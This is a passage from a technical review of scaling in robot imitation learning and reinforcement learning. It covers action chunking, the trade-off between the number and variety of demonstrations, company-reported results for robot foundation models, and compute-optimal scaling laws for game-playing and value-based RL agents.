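Robot policies that chose one motion at a time failed even with a constant supply of new demonstrations, but policies that chose 25 motions at a time, covering half a second, worked. This method, called action chunking, is now standard in robotics, though robots commonly carry out only part of each chunk before taking a new observation.

More data alone may not help a policy that chooses one action at a time to reproduce human pauses. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe people opening a drawer with a robot arm, who stop for a moment when the gripper reaches the handle before pulling. If they always wait nine steps and move on the tenth, a policy that sees only the current picture learns to wait with a probability of 90% at each step, because the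 picture hardly changes during the pause. It moves within the first four steps 34% of the time, perhaps before it has a firm grip, and is still waiting after 20 steps 12% of the time. More demonstrations make the 90% estimate more precise but don't change this behaviour. A policy that predicts a sequence of actions can learn the whole pause.

In 90 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, Lazzati and colleagues found that the image from half a second earlier predicted a person's current action better than the current image. They then tried policies that still choose an action at every step, but from an older image. The table gives success rates for the best setting of each method. Mandlekar and colleagues introduced the nut task. In the tool task, the robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it.

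| Tasks | Current picture, one action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 household tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 10 longer household tasks | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Placing a nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A policy with a fixed delay captures the pauses and also reduces compounding error, because the picture it acts on predates its latest mistakes. In a worst-case model of a smooth physical system, Lazzati and colleagues prove that an error can grow by a factor of $2^H$ over $H$ steps if the policy uses the current picture, and by at most about $(k+1)^{H/k}$ if it uses chunks or a delay of $k$ steps. For 20 steps and a delay of 10, these factors are about a million and 121. The smaller bound holds only if the policy accurately predicts the demonstrator's actions that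 far ahead.

The fixed delay performs much worse than chunking in the tool task. Lazzati and colleagues argue that chunking does better because the policy learns to predict each action from many different delays, which works like averaging several separately trained networks. Picking a delay at random at every step recovered nearly all the benefit of chunking, in simulation and in three tasks on a real robot. Training several separate networks did better still, with 87.6% success in the tool task.

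Park and Levine tested two explanations for the failure of step-by-step control. Compounding error alone seems insufficient, because a policy with a random delay also samples a new motion at every step, and it did well, though not as well as chunking. To test the effect of pauses and other habits that stretch over time, they removed these from the demonstrations by making the script draw a new plan at every step. The gap between step-by-step control and chunking shrank but did not close, so both causes may contribute. Delays alone may be less effective at high speeds. Lazzati and colleagues found that they matched chunking at 15 to 20 actions a second but not at 50 to 60.

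Park and Levine gave the step-by-step policy the last 24 observations, which should also let it learn the pauses. This lowered both the training loss and the distance to the recorded motions, but the robot performed worse. Overfitting cannot be the cause, because the policy was constantly supplied with new demonstrations. One possible reason is that the policy copied its previous motion, and another is that a longer input can differ from the training data in many more ways. Park and Levine do not determine which is correct.

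### Network size and the scale of the inputs

Policies trained on older scripted demonstrations typically have about half a million parameters, and larger networks hardly help. With the human-like script, success kept improving up to about 500 million parameters, even though each policy learned a single task and received exact positions instead of images.

One possible reason is that flow matching needs larger networks than other methods. Park and Levine tested this by converting the motions into a short code and training networks to predict it piece by piece, as a language model predicts text. Small networks did better this way than with flow matching, but performance still rose with network size, so flow matching is at most part of the reason. They also suggest that human behaviour is simply hard to copy, which is plausible but untested. This supports the idea that large networks gain more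 when demonstrations vary in style. However, the script also differs from older ones in its narrow paths and smoother motion, and Park and Levine attribute the difference mainly to those properties.

The choice of input features mattered even with unlimited demonstrations. Park and Levine trained networks on the same information at four different scales, such as with the position coordinates multiplied by 0.1 or by 10. Training and validation errors were almost identical, but success rates differed greatly. They suspected that the networks behaved differently in situations outside the demonstrations. To test this, they used the script to generate a new plan from each situation a policy reached by itself, and measured how much the policy's motion differed from the plan. This error tracked success better than the validation error did. The measure is imperfect because there may be several good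 motions and the script proposes only one.

### How this fits the smooth loss curves

The smooth curves for games mostly compare networks of one design, with the same inputs, trained on increasing amounts of data. Under those conditions, Tuyls and colleagues found that a lower loss went with a higher return. A lower loss no longer goes with a higher return when the inputs change, as with the dashboard, the longer history and the rescaled coordinates, or when training continues after the validation loss has begun to rise. Yue and colleagues fit their curve to the lowest test loss each network reached. If games behaved like Park and Levine's robot tasks, the network would not play best at that point, and a curve of return against unique data could look different from their curve of loss.

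The studies also differ in how often they reuse data. Pearce and colleagues allow at most four passes over their recordings. With Park and Levine's default settings, a network processes about 2 billion samples, so in the block task it would go through 10,000 episodes about 300 times and 50,000 episodes about 60 times. The smaller dataset gave better results in a regime where networks memorise heavily, so this does not contradict scaling laws fitted to the number of samples seen, where nearly every sample is new. Even the "unlimited" supply involves some reuse, since the network trains on each batch of 25,000 new episodes for 100,000 steps, or about six passes in the block task.

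Small errors also matter less in games than in these robot tasks. Keys are discrete, so a network can match the player exactly, and a slightly worse player scores slightly less. Most of the robot tasks give a single point for success after hundreds or thousands of precise motions. Games with a mouse and continuous movement, such as shooters, are somewhere in between. In NetHack, the best action changes more often from one keypress to the next, which should make a network less likely to just copy the previous key. Tuyls and colleagues' agents played better than earlier clones even though they received the previous key and a history of thousands of steps.

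A network trained on recordings of many people needs a long history to recognise how skilled a player is and what style they prefer. In driving and robotics, however, long histories have led networks to copy the last action and perform worse. Held-out loss improves whether the network is recognising the player or copying the last action, so it cannot be used to choose the history length. The experiment on mixed NetHack players would have to vary the history length and measure the score.

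## Robots: the number of demonstrations against their variety

Most games have the same levels for every player, but a robot outside the laboratory works in rooms where nobody recorded a demonstration. Researchers can record more demonstrations of a task in the same place, or record the task in more places and with more objects.

Until late 2024, few researchers had measured the effect of either the number or the variety of demonstrations. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 327 papers on large pretrained models for robots and found that only 13% tested how results change with scale. Twenty-six papers varied the amount of data, 22 varied the size of the network, and one varied the computation. Sartor and Thompson fitted a separate power law to every experiment with at least three data points. They concluded that success rates rise with data and model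 size, and that they rise faster than performance on language tasks does.

This is weak evidence for a law. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass through almost any three points that rise and level off. The language exponents listed for comparison come from Kaplan and colleagues and describe prediction error, not robot success rate. Researchers are also more likely to publish a scaling experiment that worked.

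### Varying places, objects and repeats separately

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) directly compared the effects of variety and repetition in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 real-robot trials. They studied two tasks in detail. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a red coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mat, facing forward, and sometimes has to push the mouse upright first.

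People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that tracks its own movement, so nobody had to take a robot to each location. For each task, the researchers built three collections, with about 120 demonstrations per object or place:

- 32 different objects in one environment
- one object in 32 environments
- 32 environments, each with its own object

They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or environments, using between one thirty-second and all of the demonstrations. They tested every policy on objects or in environments that were not in the training data. A person gave each step of the task up to 3 points, and they divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect policy scores 1. To limit bias, the testers ran several policies in random order from identical starting positions.

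With 8 training objects, policies scored above 0.8 on new objects, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. Generalizing to new environments was harder. When the training data had few environments, adding more raised the score more slowly than adding objects did.

Lin and colleagues fitted a power law to the gap between the score $S$ and a perfect 1:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{-\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the number of training objects, environments or pairs of the two, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Sartor and Thompson report fitted exponents from 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the gap takes between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many objects or environments.

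As the researchers repeated demonstrations, the score rose quickly at first and then levelled off, without following a clear power law. In a fourth collection, with 16 environments and four objects in each, it levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although the researchers had more than 6,400. With one object per environment, it levelled off at 50 demonstrations per environment, or 400 for 8 environments, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference with 16.

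Each power law is fitted to only six points, and the formula doesn't account for failures that more data cannot prevent. Lin and colleagues extrapolate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs of environments and objects, or about 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per pair. They have not tested this forecast, and it would be too optimistic if some failures come from, say, a slipping gripper.

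### A collection plan for one afternoon

The results suggest visiting 32 places, using a different object in each, and recording 50 demonstrations per place. Lin and colleagues tried this on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. The researchers tested each policy in eight new environments, with two new objects and five attempts in each environment. The ± values are standard deviations across the eight environments.

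| Task | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 0.92 | 85.0% ± 19.4% |
| Placing a mouse | 0.93 | 92.5% ± 9.7% |
| Folding a towel | 0.95 | 87.5% ± 17.1% |
| Unplugging a charger | 0.89 | 90.0% ± 14.1% |

The average success rate is close to 90%, but the large deviations mean that the robot did much worse in some rooms than in others. Each policy does only one short task. Lin and colleagues expect that tasks needing more dexterity may take more than 50 demonstrations per place.

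### Why a new kitchen teaches more than another repeat

As with the brake light on the dashboard, a policy has to learn which parts of the picture to ignore. Suppose all 120 demonstrations of pouring water come from one kitchen with white tiles and a green bottle. The network could learn to close the gripper when a certain tile disappears behind it, or to reach for anything green. Either rule might work in that kitchen and on held-out recordings from it. Another hundred demonstrations there would not expose the mistake, but a few in a kitchen with wooden walls and a clear bottle would, because the wrong rule would fail on them.

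For lighting and background, then, 120 recordings in one room count as little more than one example. A simplified model shows the consequence. Let $M$ be the number of environments and $K$ the number of demonstrations in each:

$$\text{error} = \frac{A}{M} + \frac{B}{MK}$$

The first term is the error from having seen few places, and the second is the error from having seen few demonstrations. With the invented values $A = 2$ and $B = 20$, 16 places with 50 demonstrations each give an error of 0.15. Doubling the demonstrations in the same places lowers it to 0.1375, while putting the extra demonstrations in 16 new places lowers it to 0.075. The ratio of the second term to the first depends only on $K$, the number of demonstrations per place, which would explain why Lin and colleagues' policies stopped improving at the same $K$ whether there were 8 places or 32. The fitted exponents are below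 1, so new places reduced the error more slowly in practice than this model implies.

Thirty-two places were enough partly because the part of the network that reads the camera image had already been trained on a large image collection. When Lin and colleagues trained that part from scratch, the pouring policy scored 0.03 instead of 0.90. The policy scored zero when they kept the pretrained part fixed, so that part also had to adapt to the task.

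In Lin and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the visual encoder in two steps raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90. Enlarging the part of the network that generates the motion changed the score from 0.88 to 0.90 and then 0.83. They suggest that their smallest motion network could already represent the movements in these tasks. Park and Levine's simulated robots, by contrast, needed very large networks to generate motions.

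### Thousands of hours of pretraining

A company that wants one robot to do many tasks cannot collect 1,600 demonstrations for each. Engineers usually pretrain a vision-language-action model on a large, mixed dataset, then fine-tune it on a small number of demonstrations of the task they want. This kind of model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motions.

In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on increasing amounts of data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, collected by people controlling nine types of two-armed robot. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 25 tasks with three types of robot. Both the success rate and the share of each task completed rose consistently with more pretraining data, with no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours. The trend was broadly similar on each type of robot.

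The test does not separate the effect of more hours from the effect of more variety, because a larger share of a mixed collection normally also contains more tasks and scenes. The success rates were also low. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks and four types of robot, the best version of the finished model succeeded in 16.9% of attempts after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations per task, compared with 13.0% for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. On one type of robot, the best version succeeded in all 15 attempts at one task but failed every attempt at dozens of others.

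The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. A competing model, GR00T N1.6, performed much worse than π0.5 on three of the robots but equally well on the fourth. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of data from the fourth robot in GR00T's pretraining.

Recording people's own hands costs less than recording robots. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a model trained on 20,854 hours of first-person video with labelled hand actions, and reports that the validation loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of hours:

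$$L = a - b \log D$$

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in data $D$ lowers the loss by the same amount, whereas under a power law each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the one before. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large $D$, since it would eventually predict a loss below zero, but over a limited range of $D$ it is hard to distinguish from a power law.

In the same work, the loss correlated strongly with the performance of real robots. Lin and colleagues had found that error on held-out recordings often did not match real performance, so they used scores from human testers. Both findings can hold, because a very large increase in data may improve loss and performance together even if the loss is a poor guide to which of two similar policies is better.

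### What robot companies report

The largest collections belong to companies, which also measured the results in this part themselves. Most of these companies have moved away from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that teleoperation requires both a robot and a person for every hour of data, and that the operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching.

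The start-up Generalist announced its model GEN-0 in November 2025. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a training collection of 270,000 hours of manipulation from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by 10,000 hours a week. Generalist pretrained models on different amounts of this data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks. It describes the error in predicting the next action with the standard power law for data, but leaves out the irreducible loss, which is unlikely to be zero for recordings of people.

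On a task left out of pretraining, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving, which fits the general pattern that larger networks gain more from larger datasets. In tests on real robots where the evaluators did not know which model was running, more pretraining also gave higher success rates after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data.

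Generalist's published comparison of eight datasets only weakly supports its conclusion that quality and diversity matter more than volume. One supplier provided both recordings of specific tasks and recordings of people doing whatever they liked. Pretraining on the freer recordings lowered the prediction error by 1% or less. Combining them with a third, intermediate kind raised the error by about 3% compared with using either alone, although the policy's range of motions matched the recordings better. Generalist does not report the hours in each dataset, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

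In April 2026, Generalist released GEN-1, trained on over 500,000 hours, and disclosed that neither model had seen any robot data during pretraining. The recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices. The company compared three versions on three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
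| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence that pretraining helps, because the version without pretraining had the same design as GEN-0. The comparison between GEN-0 and GEN-1 is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because the company also changed the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and changed how the model runs on the robot. Generalist does not report how GEN-1 would have performed with GEN-0's data.

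By August 2026, Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, had been pretraining for more than eight months, and its error on held-out recordings was still falling. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks when the model received a single demonstration as part of its input, with no further training. Ten small adjustments to the weights, using about 50 demonstrations per task, raised this to 83%. The announcement does not give the hours of training data or the size of the network. The company also changed the model's design during training, so the falling error does not show how much of the improvement came from data.

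Dyna Robotics announced in August 2026 that it had pretrained its model DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of first-person video. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives results for smaller amounts of video as well. After further training on robot data, the overall score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

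One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours of video and reached 90% at a million. If it was one of the 14 tasks in the average, it accounts for about 6 of the last 8 points gained, and the other tasks hardly improved with ten times the video. An average can therefore rise smoothly even when one skill improves suddenly and most others plateau.

Physical Intelligence has published less about the effect of dataset size. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) states that the company's latest model needs less data for fine-tuning, but gives no figure. On the company's website, a partner that packs online orders describes clear improvements from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6, but these models differ in more than their data. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company attributes the abilities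 of π0.7 mainly to its training recipe.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves doing chores. Its *Introducing Index* counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours of recordings. That is one new environment every 8.6 hours, much less often than in Lin and colleagues' plan, although Figure's recordings cover many more tasks. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports a sixfold increase in success at chores a month into the programme. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* notes that controlled comparisons would help establish what the new data contributes.

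### Different operators

These studies vary places, objects and hours much more carefully than they vary operators. Mandlekar and colleagues showed that operators matter by comparing one proficient person with a mixed group. Wu and colleagues reduced differences between operators before fine-tuning by telling them to slow down when touching objects, collecting 150 recordings per task and keeping the best 130.

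Pretraining collections contain far more people and probably less uniform behaviour. Generalist used different people and environments for pretraining and fine-tuning, so at least some of the benefit of pretraining carries over from one group of people to another. Figure counts each contributor's way of doing a chore as useful variety. But each contributor also brings a new home and new objects, so a gain from adding contributors could come entirely from the new surroundings. Separating the effect of people from that of surroundings would require data from many operators in the same few rooms and from a few operators in many rooms.

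## Reinforcement learning on data the agent collects itself

An agent that learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator needs no demonstrators, so it does not have the problem of combining data from good and bad players. The simulator's speed and the computing budget are the main limits on how much data it can collect.

When an agent collects its own data, the data change as its policy improves. In *StarPilot*, a side-scrolling spaceship shooter, an agent that has learned to dodge meets enemies it has never seen before, and it has to learn about them without forgetting how to get that far. A language model, by contrast, trains on much the same mixture of text throughout training. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that this loop between policy and data could give reinforcement learning its own scaling laws.

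### When the score is a poor measure

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaces the return with a measure called intrinsic performance. This is the least computation with which a network of any size in the same family reaches that return, averaged over repeated runs. The return itself can rise unevenly during training, as it does in the game *StarPilot*, more because of the game's rules than the network. Each enemy destroyed earns 1 point, and reaching the end of the level earns 10. An agent needs some skill in aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

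Suppose networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters first average 15 points after 3, 1 and 2 units of computation, respectively. The least computation needed to average 15 points is 1 unit, so every agent with that average has an intrinsic performance of 1, including the largest, which used 2 units.

By this definition, the best network at each budget has an intrinsic performance equal to the budget, so its smooth progress is not a finding. The finding is that the learning curves of all the network sizes then fit one formula:

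$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{E^{\alpha_E}}$$

Here $I$ is intrinsic performance, $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the number of steps the agent has played. The other symbols are constants, with $1/\beta = 1/\alpha_N + 1/\alpha_E$. As in the formula for language models, one term shrinks as the network grows and the other shrinks as the agent plays more. The best network size for a budget $C$ again grows as $C^a$, with $a = \alpha_E/(\alpha_N + \alpha_E)$.

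Hilton and colleagues tested this on three games with program-generated levels, a one-on-one version of the strategy game *Dota 2*, and a toy task in which the agent earns a point for correctly identifying a handwritten digit. The exponent $a$ was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the three games, about 0.76 for *Dota 2*, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digit task. They do not trust the exact values, partly because they took results for several budgets from a single run, and they think careful measurement might give about 0.5 for every task.

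For the same amount of computation, the best network for the games was smaller than the best one for generating text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. This difference is too large to be measurement error. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on *Dota 2* as on the digits.

Delayed rewards may explain part of this. If an agent gives its last 100 actions credit for a point that only one of them earned, the other 99 add noise, which takes more data to average out. In the digit task, Hilton and colleagues varied how many past actions shared the credit, from 1 to 256. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with that number. But each digit is independent of the last, so the task leaves out exploration, which is a large part of the difficulty in a real game.

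The best network size also depends on how much compute the simulator uses. If one simulator step takes as much compute as one step of a network with 100,000 parameters, shrinking the network to 10,000 parameters cuts the total compute per step by only 45%. Training a network that uses much less compute than its environment is usually wasteful.

Hilton and colleagues' fit implies that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million steps to average about 20 points in *StarPilot*, roughly 10,000 times as many as a person needs. The comparison favours people because they already know how to recognise objects on a screen.

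Intrinsic performance is defined by what the trained networks achieved, so it cannot forecast a return that no network has yet reached. Forecasting needs a measure that changes smoothly, and Hilton and colleagues found two. In *CoinRun*, where the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, the ratio of failures to successes follows a power law. In *Dota 2*, a rating based on wins and losses roughly follows one, except at the highest levels of play.

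### Elo ratings and board games

Ratings of this kind had already worked for board games. In the Elo system, player $i$'s expected score against player $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings, $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks to play the board game Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells. AlphaZero searches ahead during self-play to improve on the network's own choice of move. On every board, the best network's rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation until the network played perfectly.

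At that slope, a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two thirds. He notes that the win rate would be exactly two thirds in a much simpler game, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. Whether Hex agents work similarly, by picking the best of a pool of strategies, is an open question.

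Jones also varied the difficulty of the game by changing the size of the board. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, and curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones. With ten times as much computation in training, an agent could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search during a game.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, connected these ratings to the power laws of language models. If a rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, then the playing strength $\gamma = 10^{r/400}$ is a power law in computation. They trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, with six runs for each setting, and found nearly the same exponents in both games:

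| Relationship | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Strength against network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Strength against computation, at the best size | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best network size against computation | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The last row follows from the other two. At the best sizes, strength grows both as $N^{0.88}$ and as $C^{0.55}$, so $N$ must grow as $C^{0.55/0.88}$. Separate measurements of the best sizes agreed with this relation. The trend broke only when the agents came close to perfect play. Neumann and Gros kept most training settings fixed, so they put more weight on the existence of the power laws than on the exact exponents.

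Larger networks were also stronger after training on the same number of positions. But their error on positions labelled by a game solver was a poor predictor of how strength scaled with size. When agents imitated a single expert, by contrast, those with lower loss scored higher.

### *StarPilot* and *Craftax*

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, adapted Elo to games with only one player:

1. Set aside 1,024 copies of the game for evaluation, and have every trained agent play them.
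2. For each pair of agents, compare their returns on each copy. The higher return wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each.
3. Fit Elo ratings to the results, and set the rating of an agent that presses random keys to zero.

A return of 20 counts as the same win against a return of 19 as against a return of 5. This removes the sudden jumps in points, but it also discards the margin, and a rating gives little information about what an agent can do.

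They used this measure in *StarPilot* and in *Craftax*, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, fights and descends through levels. The agents learned with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that trains a network both to choose actions and to predict future reward. The algorithm makes an action more likely when its outcome is better than predicted.

Large runs need different training settings from small ones, and Zheng and colleagues fitted rules for those settings before comparing network sizes. The best batch size, the number of examples used for each weight update, grew by about 2.5 times in *StarPilot* and 1.8 times in *Craftax* for every tenfold increase in computation. The best learning rate hardly changed. They fitted these rules to budgets of up to $10^{16}$ operations and tested them at $10^{17}$. The predicted settings gave returns of 32.0 and 63.5, compared with 32.3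 and 64.8 for the best settings they found.

They then applied the equal-compute method to budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ operations, with ten runs for each network size. The rule $C = 6ND$ does not hold for their networks, so they measured size as $M$, the number of operations per frame, which gives $C = MD$ for $D$ frames. The best $M$ grew as $C^{0.44}$ in *StarPilot* and $C^{0.43}$ in *Craftax*. The exponents for data, 0.56 and 0.57, are 1 minus these values, not separate measurements. With ten times the computation, the best network uses about 2.7 times as many operations per frame and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames. Tuyls and colleagues found nearly the same split when they used the equal-compute method in their small NetHack test.

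Earlier studies of reinforcement learning had mostly not checked their forecasts on larger runs. The table compares the fits' forecasts with results at 10 and 100 times the largest budget used for fitting.

| | *StarPilot*, forecast | *StarPilot*, result | *Craftax*, forecast | *Craftax*, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best size at 10 times, million operations per frame | 485 | 369 | 27.3 | 26.5 |
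| Elo at 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Elo at 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The forecast network size for *StarPilot* was 31% too large, but this lowered the rating by only about 8 points, so the exact size matters little. Forecasts based on average return did much worse. In *Craftax*, a straight line did not fit even the returns used to make the forecast.

At 100 times the budget, both forecasts were about 80 points too high, so an agent that met the forecast would beat the real one in about 61% of comparisons. The fitted lines predict gains of 241 points in *StarPilot* and 224 in *Craftax* from the last tenfold increase in budget. Networks of the recommended size gained about 210 points in *StarPilot* but only about 120 in *Craftax*. Either progress in *Craftax* is starting to level off, or the recommended size or settings were wrong for the largest budget,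 at which Zheng and colleagues trained only one size.

The *Craftax* agent nevertheless reached 54.0% of the maximum return after 135 billion frames, against 20.6% for the best previously published agent after 4 billion. Zheng and colleagues accepted the large amount of data because they aimed to make the best use of computation. The earlier agent also used a different training algorithm and a transformer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. At 20 frames a second, 135 billion frames would be about 1.9 million hours of human play, over 200 times as much as Yue and colleagues recorded.

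### Where a smaller network won

Although the overall trend in *Craftax* is smooth, Zheng and colleagues found that the larger of two networks was better at $10^{14}$ operations, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and better again at $10^{15}$.

They trace this to the game's rules. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way down, but on the first level the way into the dungeon is always open. Fighting is easier to learn than finding the entrance, which is surrounded by rock. At $10^{14}$ operations, agents of both sizes earned most of their reward by fighting and rarely entered the dungeon. At $3 \times 10^{14}$, they had learned to enter the dungeon and avoided fights on the way.

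An agent that swaps one skill for another does not need a larger network to hold both. With the same amount of computation, a smaller network plays more frames, so it can make the swap sooner. The success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon support this explanation, but Zheng and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. They link it to ray interference, in which learning about one source of reward suppresses learning about another. A different algorithm might not show the reversal, and they doubt that every game has a scaling law.

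Demonstrations avoid this problem because an expert's recordings include fights and dungeon entrances from the start of training. Additional skills then always give the model more to fit, so extra capacity stays useful.

### Learning from the agent's own estimates

Actor-critic agents like Zheng and colleagues' train on recent play and then discard it. Other methods store experience in what researchers call a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, which helps when play is slow or expensive. Many of these are value-based. Their network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and training reduces the temporal-difference error:

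$$\big(r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s', a') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 (not the playing strength above), and $\bar{Q}$ is a slightly older copy of the network. Suppose the network estimates 10, the reward is 1, and the copy estimates 12 for the next situation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 12 = 12.88$, so training raises the estimate.

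Unlike in behaviour cloning, where the target is a recorded human action, most of the target here comes from the network's own estimate, so an error can feed into later targets. The targets also change as the network learns. Networks trained this way can gradually lose the ability to fit new targets, a problem known as plasticity loss.

For years, enlarging the network often made value-based agents worse or caused training to diverge. Researchers stabilised wider networks with normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through each layer to a standard range, and regularisation, which discourages extreme weights. These changes made it possible to look for scaling laws in value-based methods.

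Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied how often to reuse each step of experience. They call the number of weight updates per new step the update-to-data ratio, $\sigma$. In simulated control tasks, the number of steps needed to reach a given return fell as

$$D(\sigma) = D_{min} + \left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D_{min}$, $b$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Suppose a task needs 2 million steps with one update per step, that $D_{min}$ is 1 million, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5. With four updates per step, the agent needs 1.5 million steps. It saves a quarter of the data, but makes 6 million updates instead of 2 million. The better choice depends on whether play or computation costs more.

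Reusing stored experience can cause overfitting. The experience comes from older versions of the policy, so a network that fits it closely can still estimate values poorly in the situations the current policy encounters. Many updates also increase plasticity loss. With network size fixed, Rybkin and colleagues found that smaller batches reduced overfitting and lower learning rates reduced plasticity loss, and that the best value of each followed a power law in $\sigma$, the number of updates per environment step.

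Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added network size by varying the width from 256 to 4,096 units. Their formula for the data needed gains a term:

$$D(\sigma, N) = D_{min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger network needs less experience to reach the same return, at least in these simulated robot tasks. Agents that scaled only data reuse needed 26% more data on average than agents that scaled both reuse and network size, and agents that scaled only network size needed 11% more. The formula's average error was 10.0% on the settings used to fit it and 18.0% on settings beyond them. Many combinations of reuse and network size did about equally well, and the best one varied by task.

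Small networks did badly with large batches, which normally make training more accurate. Fu and colleagues argue that this happens because a small network cannot keep its estimates for different situations separate, so correcting one estimate disturbs others, and the disturbed estimates then become targets. To test this, they trained a separate network only to copy the main network's targets. When the main network was small, even a large copying network had a high error on held-out experience. Extra capacity helped much more in the main network than in the copying network.

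Results from small amounts of data can also mislead researchers about which algorithm to scale. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, shows with theory and large experiments that algorithms can rank differently with little data than with a lot.

### From four layers to a thousand

Fu and colleagues varied only width because earlier work had found that extra depth helped value-based agents less than extra width. Networks that control simulated robots from positions and speeds usually have two to five layers, while large language models can have a hundred or more.

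One reason is that the training signal can weaken as it travels back through the layers. If each layer passes on 80% of it, 41% is left after 4 layers and less than a millionth after 64. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that shifting data worsens this loss. Plain networks collapsed as the researchers added layers, while networks with extra connections from the image features to every later layer kept learning. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns the signal into weight changes, also helped.

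*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) combined three known remedies. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the block. Layer normalisation keeps each layer's numbers in a standard range, and a smooth function called Swish replaces the usual activation function between layers. Removing the normalisation or replacing Swish made deep networks perform much worse.

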